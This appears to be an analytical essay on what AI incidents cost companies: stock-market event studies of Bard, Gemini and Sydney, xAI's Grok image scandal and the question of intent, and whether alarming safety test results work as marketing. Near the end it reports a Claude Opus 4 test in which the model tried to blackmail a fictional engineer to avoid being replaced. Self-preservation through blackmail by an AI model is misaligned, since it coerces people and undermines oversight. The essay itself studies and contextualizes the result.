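US-listed companies have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to such filings and found that companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 cases. Amazon had warned of the relevant kind of risk before just 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. One explanation it offers is that a single incident at a company of that size doesn't matter enough to investors. But the study measured disclosures, not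 financial losses, so some expensive failures may have gone unreported.

The ranking by type of failure matters more for viral misbehavior. The ranking would make sense if customers mostly punish harm to themselves, because wrong answers harm a chatbot's own users, while offensive ones may mainly harm other people. Tay's racist posts and Grok's sexualized images are closer to failures of fairness and safety, so an average that includes accuracy failures may overstate what such scandals cost shareholders.

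Song and colleagues also found that the losses were larger in more recent years. That trend may not have continued after 2024, because investors have had much more warning. In 2023, only 12% of the companies in the S&P 500 listed AI among the material risks in their annual reports, but by 2025 72% did, according to figures that Allmendinger and colleagues quote. They also cite a 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors learn less from news that a chatbot produced offensive output if the company had already warned them it might.

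*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger loss, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% across five US banks and financial firms. With a sample this small, one extreme loss can determine the average. If four of the firms had lost 2% and the fifth 97%, the average loss would be 21%. The firms with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have caused those problems, but firms already in trouble might also have been more likely to have an incident, or to have other bad news on the same days.

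The 21% figure is also far larger than the losses found in related research. According to Méndez-Suárez and colleagues, event studies of corporate scandals generally find losses of about 1% to 2%. AI announcements in general move shares even less. Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, found an average three-day return of −0.176% across 526 announcements by large European companies. Showing that AI incidents typically cost a company a fifth of its value would take much stronger evidence than a sample of five firms.

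Méndez-Suárez and colleagues studied 31 fines of at least €450,000 under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. They counted them all as penalties for unethical AI practices, which is a very broad reading, since British Airways' fine, for example, followed a data breach. Only three of the 31 fines came with a statistically significant loss, and one or two would be expected by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

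One of those three losses also shows that statistical significance doesn't prove cause. Google's shares did 8.9% worse than predicted in the days around a €5 million fine dated March 11, 2020, when stock markets were crashing because of the pandemic. A fine that small can't explain a loss of tens of billions of dollars to Google's shareholders.

Méndez-Suárez and colleagues conclude that investors see a fine as worth paying. That may be right, but investors could also have allowed for the fines months earlier, when they learned of the investigations.

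They also found smaller losses for repeat offenders. Each additional fine a company received in 2020–2022 was associated with a CAR about 4 percentage points higher. If this held for AI scandals, a company that misbehaved often would lose less market value in each one. But Meta was the only company in the sample with four fines, so the result depends heavily on Meta. The count also covers the whole period, so Meta is treated as having four fines even at the time of its first, when investors couldn't have known about the other three.

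### How cyberattack losses lost their significance

Researchers have run event studies of cyberattacks since 2003, with bigger samples than anyone has for AI failures. Their experience suggests that an average loss can look much more certain than it is.

In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) used 106,248 newswire headlines to identify 119 listed North American companies that had suffered cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over a three-day window was −0.89%. This was highly significant by the usual test (p well below 0.01), but was no longer significant after they made two corrections.

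The first correction is for volatility. Share prices move more than usual, in both directions, on days with big news, so a test that compares those days with quiet ones will count some of this extra movement as an effect of the event.

The second deals with clustering. If ten similar companies suffer attacks in the same month, anything else that moves their industry will affect all ten, so they provide much less information than ten unrelated cases. With $N$ events, a standard deviation of $s$ for each CAR and an average correlation of $r$ between them, the standard error of the average is

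$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

Even a tiny correlation between events matters when $N$ is large. For example, if 120 independent events have an average loss of 1% and a standard deviation of 5%, the standard error is 0.46% and the loss is statistically significant ($t$ = −2.2). With an average correlation of 0.02, the standard error rises to 0.84% and the loss is no longer significant ($t$ = −1.2).

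The estimated loss was still 0.89% after the corrections, but they showed that chance could plausibly have produced it. Some kinds of incident still stood out. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a newer version of the research by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, reports average losses of 1.3% for data breaches and 5.2% for companies in the health sector.

Clustering is probably a worse problem for AI failures. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched. Their shares often rise and fall together, so a hundred incidents spread among them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent observations would.

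Not everyone agrees that losses from cyberattacks are so uncertain. In *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) examined 776 attacks on US-listed companies over the same years and put the average loss at $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. They used a different database of incidents, so the disagreement may come partly from the samples and not only the statistics.

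They also found that shares fell further when major outlets such as the *Financial Times* and CNN covered the attack. This suggests that publicity itself can add to the loss, although major outlets also tend to cover the worst attacks. Companies lost more after a first attack than after later ones, which supports the idea that investors react less to repeated trouble. The sample here is better than the one that relied on Meta's fines.

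It is also unclear how long such losses last. One earlier study that Maréchal and colleagues review found a significant fall only on the day after a breach announcement, while another found that shares were still 3.5% behind after a year.

### Alphabet's two bad weeks

Google introduced its chatbot Bard on Monday, February 6, 2023. In a promotional video, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters reported the mistake on Wednesday, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day. Coulter and Bensinger report in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that the shares fell as much as 9%, with trading volume nearly three times its usual level.

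Investors probably took the telescope mistake as a sign of a bigger problem, such as Google rushing out a product that wasn't ready, since the mistake alone is unlikely to have destroyed $100 billion of future profits. They also had other reasons to sell. Google's event the same day "failed to dazzle", according to Reuters, and Microsoft had launched its new Bing the day before. An event study with daily prices can't separate three pieces of news that arrived within about a day and a half. Minute-by-minute prices might show whether the shares fell when Reuters published its story or during the event.

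Shareholders lost the $100 billion on paper, but Google didn't have to pay it. A lower share price can still hurt a company by making acquisitions and employees' stock awards more expensive, but Google's cash and advertising revenue didn't change between Tuesday and Thursday. The shares had risen 15% since the start of the year, so they were still up about 6% after falling 8%.

A year later, Alphabet had a scandal closer to viral misbehavior. Its Gemini model had produced historically inaccurate images, including Asian people as Nazi soldiers, and critics accused it of bias against white people. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on February 22, 2024. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports that Alphabet's shares then fell 5.4%, reducing its market value from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion.

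The wider market's decline explains little of that fall. Fox Business reported that the S&P 500 fell 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.6% over the same days. If Alphabet normally moves one for one with the market ($\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$), its abnormal return was −5.1% against the S&P 500 and −4.8% against the Nasdaq. On that assumption, market movements leave $86 billion to $92 billion of the $96.9 billion headline loss unexplained.

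The timing casts more doubt on the claim that the images caused the loss. The shares fell 4.5% on Monday, February 26, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response*, so they fell only about 1% over the other days combined. By Monday the images had been public for days and Google had already paused the feature. If investors had cared mainly about the images, they should have sold the week before.

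Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings* suggests a better explanation. Melius Research analyst Ben Reitzes warned investors that problems with Google's AI tools could make people see the company as "an unreliable source for AI" and create an opening for competitors. On this view, the images mattered as evidence about whether Google could defend its search business. That is an evaluation effect, but it concerns the whole company, not just the image generator.

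Alphabet's market value grew despite both losses. An 8% fall worth $100 billion implies that the company was worth about $1.25 trillion before the Bard error. By the week of the Gemini pause, it was worth over 40% more, though it might have grown further without the error.

### Why Sydney didn't sink Microsoft

A week after Alphabet's shares fell, Fortune (2023) reported errors in Microsoft's demonstration of the new Bing. That same week, the Bing chatbot, Sydney, made worldwide news for its threats and declarations of love. Yet Microsoft's share price hadn't plummeted, according to an article in The Conversation that month.

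The absence of a crash doesn't rule out a considerable loss or gain. Microsoft was worth roughly $2 trillion at the time. If its abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, as in the invented example, a three-day CAR would have to exceed about 5.2% to be significant. An event study would therefore miss any effect of Sydney smaller than about $100 billion. Microsoft had said that one percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue, so any realistic gain or loss from a few weeks of strange conversations would be far too small to detect.

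Tay is an even less promising case for finding an effect on share prices. Microsoft wasn't selling Tay, so investors had no expected profits from it to write off. They might have worried about Microsoft's reputation or its competence in AI, but in 2016 few people valued the company based on its chatbots.

The Conversation explains the contrast between the companies by their starting positions: "Google can only go down, and Microsoft up." That is a reasonable description of their shares of the search market, but it can't be literally true of their share prices. If investors had been sure that Alphabet's stock could only fall, they would have sold it, and the price would have dropped, before Bard made any mistake.

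A better version of the argument concerns how much each company had at stake. Suppose Alphabet would lose $500 billion in value if a rival with better AI broke its hold on search. News that made investors think this was 20 percentage points more likely would reduce Alphabet's value by $100 billion (0.2 × $500 billion). Bing had hardly any search profits to lose and could gain from anything that weakened Google. On the day Alphabet fell, Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% before losing part of the gain, according to a version of the same Reuters report in Inquirer Business (2023).

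Microsoft's investors could also have judged Sydney's behavior less harshly than Alphabet's investors judged Bard's error. Sydney's argumentative, sulky and flirtatious replies made it seem unreliable but also surprisingly capable, whereas Bard's factual mistake in its own advertisement looked careless. The RBC analyst who thought Microsoft's reputation had improved took roughly this view. Most of Microsoft's profits also came from cloud computing and office software, which Sydney didn't threaten.

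This comparison involves only two companies, and they failed in different ways. Bard's failure was one of accuracy, the type that Song and colleagues found most damaging. Microsoft's shares might also have fallen if its profit had depended on Bing's answers as much as Alphabet's did on Google's.

### A valuation without a market

Event studies can't cover companies without publicly traded shares, and those companies are behind many of the best-known AI incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI alone had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

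xAI was private during both of Grok's scandals. Investors went on funding it after the "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025. When it merged with SpaceX in February 2026, only weeks after the outcry over sexualized images, the deal valued it at $250 billion. It is tempting to conclude that the scandals did xAI no harm, or even that they raised its value.

xAI's valuation shows that the scandals didn't make the company worthless to investors. It can't establish much more, because nobody knows what the valuation would have been without them. Researchers can use daily share prices to study a three-day window, but a private company gets a new price only when it raises money or changes hands, which may happen once or twice a year. In the several months between two such dates, xAI also released Grok 4, added image and video generation and built more computing capacity, while investors' enthusiasm for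 AI companies rose and fell, all of which could have affected the valuation too.

The $250 billion is also weaker evidence of value than a stock market price. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had to agree to the price. SpaceX paid in its own shares, so the stated values mattered mainly for dividing the combined company between the two groups of owners. If a merger values one company at $100 billion and the other at $400 billion, the owners of the first get a fifth of the combined company. They would get the same fifth if both values were doubled.

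Grok's extra users also couldn't have accounted for much of the $250 billion valuation. Grok and X subscriptions brought in about $365 million in 2025, so the valuation was almost 700 times that revenue. If the scandals had doubled subscription revenue, which is far more than any estimate implies, and investors had valued each extra dollar at $20, the increase would have added $7.3 billion, or 3% of the valuation. The rest had to come from other things, such as X's advertising business, xAI's data centers and hopes for future products.

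Grok's owner, SpaceX, now has a daily share price because it went public later in 2026. But Grok is a small part of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. The effect of a future Grok scandal would be about as hard to find in SpaceX's share price as Sydney's was in Microsoft's.

### When the news is about someone else

News about one AI company can also move the shares of others, in the same direction or the opposite one. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes both effects. When Intel announced long delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell sharply and those of its rival AMD rose, because investors expected AMD to take Intel's customers. When US regulators approved an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen in June 2021, Eli Lilly's shares rose too, because its similar drug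 now looked more likely to be approved.

An AI scandal might send customers to a competitor, as investors seem to have expected for a few hours when Bard's error lifted Microsoft's shares. Or it might make people doubt the whole technology and invite regulation that affects everyone. Durongkadej and colleagues found a small industry-wide effect of this kind among banks, with the financial industry as a whole losing 0.13% over three days after an AI incident.

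These spillovers also distort event studies, because the market index that researchers use as a benchmark contains the affected companies. If a chatbot's failure lifts its maker's competitors, a technology index will rise, so the maker's predicted return will be too high and its abnormal return will look worse than it should. If the failure drags the competitors down as well, the index will fall and the maker's loss will look smaller than it should.

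Alphabet is big enough to distort the benchmark by itself. If it made up 4% of the S&P 500 in February 2024, its 5.4% fall accounted for about 0.2 points of the index's 0.3% decline, and the other companies hardly fell. Measured against those companies, Alphabet's abnormal return was about −5.3%, slightly worse than the −5.1% from subtracting the whole index's return. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected companies out of the benchmark or using intraday prices.

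Competitors' share prices offer one way to learn about a company that isn't publicly traded. In early February 2026 Anthropic, which was still private, introduced an add-on that lets its model Claude review contracts and do other routine legal work. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, then fell. Investors evidently thought the product was good enough to take business from them. In principle, a Grok scandal could likewise raise or lower the share prices of Alphabet or Meta. But both companies earn most of their money from advertising, and even a few million people switching between free chatbots would be very unlikely to move either company's shares by a measurable amount.

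## Do companies provoke these scandals on purpose?

A company can benefit from a scandal it didn't want, so the jump in Grok's downloads in January 2026 doesn't show that xAI set out to cause an outrage. Prosecutors in Paris suspect that xAI caused it deliberately. Two US states instead accuse Elon Musk's companies of removing safeguards to win users. The companies blame people who misused the product.

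These accounts describe different attitudes, and each would leave different evidence:

| Attitude | What the company does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets out to cause an outrage for the publicity | Messages from before the event that predict the outrage and welcome it |
| Loosening | Weakens guardrails to gain use, knowing that a scandal may follow | A decision to allow the content, made for the sake of growth by people who knew the risk |
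| Neglect | Gives safety too little time, staff or attention | Skipped tests, tiny teams and unanswered warnings, with no decision to allow the content |
| Exploiting | Takes advantage of a scandal once it has begun | Promotion during the outcry, partial fixes, charging for the disputed feature |

A company can show more than one of these in the same episode. Exploiting is the easiest to prove because much of it happens in public. People easily mistake it for planning. A company that planned a scandal would certainly exploit it, but a company caught by surprise might do so too.

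### What former employees described

The most detailed evidence about xAI's motives comes from Siddiqui and colleagues' February 2026 investigation in the *Washington Post*. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Some sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Musk and xAI didn't respond to detailed questions.

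| Finding | Support |
|---|---|
| xAI asked staff to sign a waiver about working with sexual and violent content | Two former employees and a copy of the waiver |
| Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds" | Two people |
| xAI at first told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's training data | Three people |
| xAI had changed that rule by summer 2025 | Two people |
| xAI instructed its chatbot companions to hold users' attention with emotion and sex | Source code from Grok's website, which the *Post* verified |
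| X's safety teams repeatedly warned management about sexual images of children and celebrities | Two people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two people |
| Grok obeyed about 90% of requests to "undress" someone | One person's estimate |

The counts can't be added together, because the same two people may account for several of the findings. The documents are stronger evidence than the interviews, but they aren't about the images that caused the scandal.

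Staff on xAI's human data team, which helps shape how Grok responds, received the waiver in the spring of 2025. They had to accept that their work would expose them to content that might be "disturbing, traumatizing". The waiver isn't damning on its own, since people who train a model to refuse explicit requests also have to read them. The change in the review rule is stronger evidence that somebody had decided Grok should handle sexual material. xAI had previously told staff to skip such material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer, one person who worked on the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine, and another employee's team was regularly training Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

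Musk repeatedly promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings, which recorded how long people spent conversing with Grok. xAI's instructions for its companions show how a product can be designed to raise such a metric. They told Ani, the flirtatious anime character, to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to demand the user's undivided adoration. Another companion's instructions suggested a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. This is good evidence that xAI used sexual content to improve retention. But Ani is fictional and her users chose to talk to her, so the instructions don't show that xAI wanted anyone to undress real women.

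The accounts of ignored warnings fit both loosening and neglect. Two people described repeated warnings to X's management, in meetings and messages, which suggests that managers knew of the risk and went ahead. But two people also said X's safety teams had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI, so some warnings may never have reached anyone who could act on them.

The small safety team is also weaker evidence of intent than it seems. It worked to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so it wasn't the only protection against abusive images. A few senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety and the model's behavior. Three of those leaders announced their departures in early December, the month xAI added its image-editing tools to X.

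Even if the internal warnings did not get through, xAI had public ones. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. On August 15, fifteen groups asked authorities to investigate Grok's image generator, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). The generator was then a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos. Four months later, xAI let everyone on X edit other people's pictures.

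### What Musk said and did during the scandal

Musk joined in on December 31, when he shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. According to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit against his companies, he commented "Perfect" and reacted to other users' posts with laughing emojis. He also shared a picture of a SpaceX rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. The city argues that these posts worked as marketing for the feature people were abusing.

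Grok posted far more images in the days after Musk's post, but the post was not the only cause. The editing feature was new, and users were already copying one another's requests when Musk joined in. He probably made the trend bigger, and he showed users that the owner of both companies found it funny.

As governments condemned the images, Musk advertised Grok's success. He wrote, "Grok now hitting #1 on the App Store in one country after another!" and attributed slow responses to "heavy usage growth". He credited the success to Grok's up-to-the-second information and didn't mention the images.

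Musk also denied the most serious charge, saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and adding "Literally zero", as quoted in Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*. He denied only nudity, but the complaints also concerned children in minimal clothing. The estimate of 23,000 sexualized images that appeared to show children, published later that month, included images of underwear and swimwear, so it could be right even if Musk's statement was true.

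He said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" sometimes gets around this, and that xAI then fixes the bug at once. The restrictions X announced in January don't fit this explanation well. X said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". A company that considered such images a bug would presumably have blocked them everywhere.

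Baltimore's lawyers also cite an admission from Grok's account of "isolated cases" involving minors. The post ends with "(214 chars)", which suggests that the chatbot wrote it and no executive checked it. It is therefore poor evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or intended.

Musk's posts show that he exploited the scandal, but they say much less about whether he planned it. Evidence $E$ changes the odds of a plan according to Bayes' rule:

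$$\frac{P(\text{plan}\mid E)}{P(\text{no plan}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{plan})}{P(\text{no plan})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{plan})}{P(E\mid\text{no plan})}$$

Musk's jokes and boasts are only weak evidence that he planned the outrage, because he would quite likely have posted them anyway. He often makes sexual jokes in public. He sells a line of Teslas under the name "S3XY" and once proposed a university with a lewd acronym. Suppose the chance of such posts is 90% if he planned the outrage and 60% if he didn't. Someone who initially saw a 5% chance of a plan should then raise it to only about 7%. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.

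### The Paris prosecutors' theory

The Paris prosecutor's office is the only authority known to have raised the possibility that a scandal was planned. Its cybercrime unit began investigating X in January 2025 over claims that X's algorithm was biased. Prosecutors later extended the investigation to Holocaust denial by Grok and to the sexualized images, and they searched X's Paris offices on February 3, 2026.

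On March 17, French prosecutors alerted the US Justice Department and the SEC. They said the controversy over deepfakes "may have been deliberately generated in order to artificially boost the value" of X and xAI (CP24, *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*). The supposed motive was a stock market listing planned for June by SpaceX, which had just merged with xAI. The prosecutors added that X had been "clearly losing momentum" (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*).

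The evidence prosecutors have made public is thin. *Le Monde* reported that they read several of Musk's posts from the height of the controversy as "incitements" to make abusive images. If they are right, Musk encouraged abuse that was already happening, which would be serious but wouldn't show that he planned it.

xAI may have had a motive to provoke the scandal, but not an especially strong one. SpaceX announced its merger with xAI only on February 2, a month after the images spread, though Musk controlled both companies and could have had it in mind earlier. Rising user numbers might have made xAI look more valuable to SpaceX's other shareholders and to future investors. But Grok's subscriptions were a tiny part of xAI's $250 billion valuation, and the scandal brought investigations on several continents just before SpaceX needed to attract buyers for its shares.

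The US Justice Department refused to help the French, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Petrequin. It reportedly told them in a two-page letter that their requests would draw the United States into a "politically charged criminal proceeding". Musk welcomed the report and wrote, "This needs to stop." In the letter, as reported, the department objects to France prosecuting an American social network at all. It doesn't address whether anyone stoked the controversy, so the letter is no evidence for or against the theory.

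Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, didn't appear for voluntary interviews on April 20. On May 7 the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a status that French judges can give a suspect long before any trial. Musk had called the original inquiry politically motivated.

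The judges apparently hadn't done so by late August. On August 28 Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Johanna Brousse, the head of the cybercrime section, was calling for Musk's formal investigation in a book due out on September 2. The offenses that Petrequin and Reuters list include complicity in spreading sexual images of children, but not inflating a company's value, so the move in May doesn't mean any judge has endorsed the theory that the scandal was planned. Investigators may have found more in the February search than they have disclosed, but nobody has yet produced a message or a witness from before the scandal showing that Musk or xAI wanted one.

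### What the American states allege

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, accusing them of loosening safeguards for gain. Virginia says xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Virginia also alleges that Musk led the decision to set Grok apart through sexual content, as The Record (2026) reports in *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images*.

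Although some of Virginia's language sounds like an accusation of planning, a company can release a product on purpose without intending everything that people do with it. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that the companies "intentionally released a product" that flooded their platforms with child sexual abuse material.

Both suits draw heavily on news reports, so they don't independently confirm the *Post*'s findings. Virginia's suit does add the standing instructions that guide Grok's behavior, which xAI published. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. Someone at xAI had to write those words, so they are better evidence of a decision than a small safety team is. But xAI may have written them to stop Grok from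 refusing harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a girl on a bicycle.

### The case for an innocent explanation

Haste and competition can explain much of this misbehavior. xAI started in 2023, years behind its main rivals, and had only about thirty employees in April 2024. Devin Kim joined as an engineer that month, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026), which Kim's lawyers filed against xAI after it fired him. Kim says he lived in the office for his first four months. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, called AI safety "useless" and indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly.

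Kim's account is unusually favorable to Musk for a lawsuit against Musk's company. He says that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba didn't follow those directions. Kim traces the "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025 to Musk's desire for Grok to reject whatever he considered "woke". He alleges that xAI tried to correct a suspected bias with clumsy instructions when it should have fixed the training. If so, the posts came the day before the launch of Grok 4 because staff were rushing to change the system, not because anyone thought the posts would help sell a $300 subscription.

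Kim is suing over his dismissal, so he has a reason to say that xAI ignored his warnings. He also left in September 2025 and can't have seen how xAI decided to add image editing to X that December. But his account of Musk is broadly compatible with the *Post*'s. Musk could have wanted legal compliance and safety tests and also wanted Grok to offer as much sexual content as the law allowed.

xAI had also advertised its permissiveness since long before it could have hoped to profit from this particular scandal. It promoted Grok from the start as a chatbot with a "rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions" other systems reject. People who sincerely believe that rival chatbots are prudish and censorious will remove restrictions even if it gains them no users. Some of what looks like a growth strategy may have been conviction, and some may have been Musk's taste in jokes.

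Users also played a large part in producing these images. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company, by then called SpaceXSI, as saying in November that the people who made illegal images had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Users did trade prompts for getting around Grok's limits. In July xAI had sued a user whom it accused of doing so, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

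Users may well have circumvented safeguards to get the most extreme images, but that doesn't explain most of the scandal. Getting Grok to put a woman in a bikini took only a simple request, and Grok did it publicly millions of times. If the estimate of 90% compliance is roughly right, Grok had little safeguard against such requests.

### Which attitude fits

The evidence on the image scandal best fits loosening, made worse by neglect and followed by exploiting. The changed review rule, the companions' instructions and the advertised "spicy" mode show that xAI chose sexual content, and the emphasis on time spent suggests it did so at least partly for growth. Given the public warnings, it is hard to believe that nobody there saw the risk, but there is no proof that a particular person weighed the danger to real women and children and accepted it. Internal messages could settle that, and the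 states' lawsuits may make some public.

Musk's boasts about app rankings are enough to show that he exploited the scandal. The paywall is more ambiguous. On January 8, Grok began answering requests for images with a link to buy a subscription. Virginia says this simply made the abuse profitable, but charging also reduces the number of people who can abuse a tool and makes them easier to trace. xAI later advertised for more safety staff, which it had little reason to do if it wanted the outrage to continue.

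The July 2025 episode looks more like neglect, if Kim is right about its cause. Tay does too, since Microsoft had no way to sell it and withdrew it within a day. Sydney is closer to a risk that Microsoft accepted, given OpenAI's reported warning, but Microsoft restricted it the day after the *New York Times* published its most notorious conversation. There is no good evidence that a company planned any of these episodes.

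### How a reward works without a plan

A company doesn't have to want a scandal for the rewards of scandal to affect its choices. Suppose a looser feature would earn a company $G$ and has a probability $q$ of causing a scandal. The scandal would cost $L$ in fines, repairs and lost customers, but would bring in $B$ from people who hear of the product through the coverage. A company that cares only about money releases the feature if

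$$G + q\,(B - L) > 0$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that dropping a safeguard gains a company $G$ = \$10 million but carries a $q$ = 20% chance of a scandal that costs it $L$ = \$60 million. If the scandal's publicity is worth nothing, the company should expect to lose \$2 million by dropping the safeguard, so it keeps it. If the publicity is worth \$20 million, the company should expect to gain \$2 million, so it drops the safeguard. It still hopes to avoid a scandal, which would turn a \$10 million gain into a \$30 million loss. Everyone involved could honestly deny wanting the outrage, even though the value of the publicity had changed the decision.

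A company can end up encouraging a scandal without anyone planning it. If managers judge staff by how many seconds people spend with Grok, staff will tend to keep changes that raise that number and drop changes that lower it. An hour spent making abusive images counts the same as an hour of homework help, and the harm to the women pictured isn't counted. A filter that turns abusers away would lower the number, so staff would have a reason to drop it.

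Experience can also weaken the case for safeguards. After the "MechaHitler" posts, Grok's downloads and revenue rose. The launch of Grok 4 probably caused most of that, but managers at xAI could see that Grok had kept growing despite its worst publicity to date. A few months later, that would have made it harder for anyone there to argue that safeguards on image editing were worth the delay or the lost users.

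## Do alarming test results published by AI companies work as marketing?

Musk denied the worst accusations about Grok's images, but other AI companies voluntarily publish alarming findings about their own models. Critics suspect they do this to attract customers and investors.

Outsiders can see a product misbehave in public, but they mostly have to take a company's word for what happened in a test. Public misbehavior is also more likely to hurt people. Both kinds of story can go viral, since anxiety and anger make people share things, and both can make the product look powerful. A test result should hurt sales less, though, because customers can assume that the company found the problem before they did.

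Alarming test results should also work better as marketing when they show what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer, than when they show how it behaves when it has a choice. A bank might pay for a model that finds security holes, but hardly any employer wants an assistant that blackmails the staff.

### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory with no product to sell. Its new model, GPT-2, continued any passage a user typed in, sometimes coherently for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. OpenAI inferred this danger from how well GPT-2 wrote. It hadn't caught anyone misusing the model in these ways, and no test had shown the model misbehaving.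 OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

Press coverage could turn this caution into praise. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, wrote that GPT-2's abilities were "so impressive" that OpenAI had decided to release a limited version. OpenAI's stated reason for holding back the full model was its possible misuses, which the article listed later.

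OpenAI then released the model in steps. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8% of the full size and the second, released in May, was about a quarter. A version about half the full size followed in August, and the whole model in November.

Nobody could buy GPT-2, so there were no sales to measure. OpenAI's first commercial product, released in June 2020, ran on a newer model, GPT-3. The publicity around GPT-2 may have helped OpenAI recruit staff or attract investment. OpenAI ended its 2019 announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July. But Microsoft could examine OpenAI's technology for itself, and no one has shown that headlines about GPT-2 influenced the investment.

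### Claude Opus 4 and the invented affair

The most famous result in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 was that the model tried to blackmail an engineer. Testers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails revealing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The test gave it few options besides blackmail or accepting replacement. When testers allowed it more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

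Headlines left out most of this context. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* presented an invented engineer as Anthropic staff, though the article explained that the setting was fictional. PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline, where readers could easily mistake it for the rate at which Claude blackmails people in general, and gave the context further down.

Some reports also said Anthropic had rated the model Level 3 on its four-point risk scale because of the blackmail. It had never rated a model so high. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the rating largely concerned whether the model could help someone produce nuclear or biological weapons. The mistaken reports made odd behavior in a contrived test look like an official measure of the model's power.

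No one has published an estimate of how the story affected sales, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the model's launch on the same day. Claude's mobile revenue grew more slowly that summer than Gemini's, though Gemini had no comparable story. But Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and app-store figures leave out nearly all of that revenue.

Pritzos reports in the newsletter *Between Calls #3* that Anthropic grew from $1 billion to $30 billion, apparently in annualized revenue, over about 15 months ending around April 2026. That growth makes it hard to argue that the blackmail story scared many business customers away. It doesn't show that the story attracted any, since a few days of headlines can't explain a thirtyfold increase.

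### Mythos Preview, for selected customers

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

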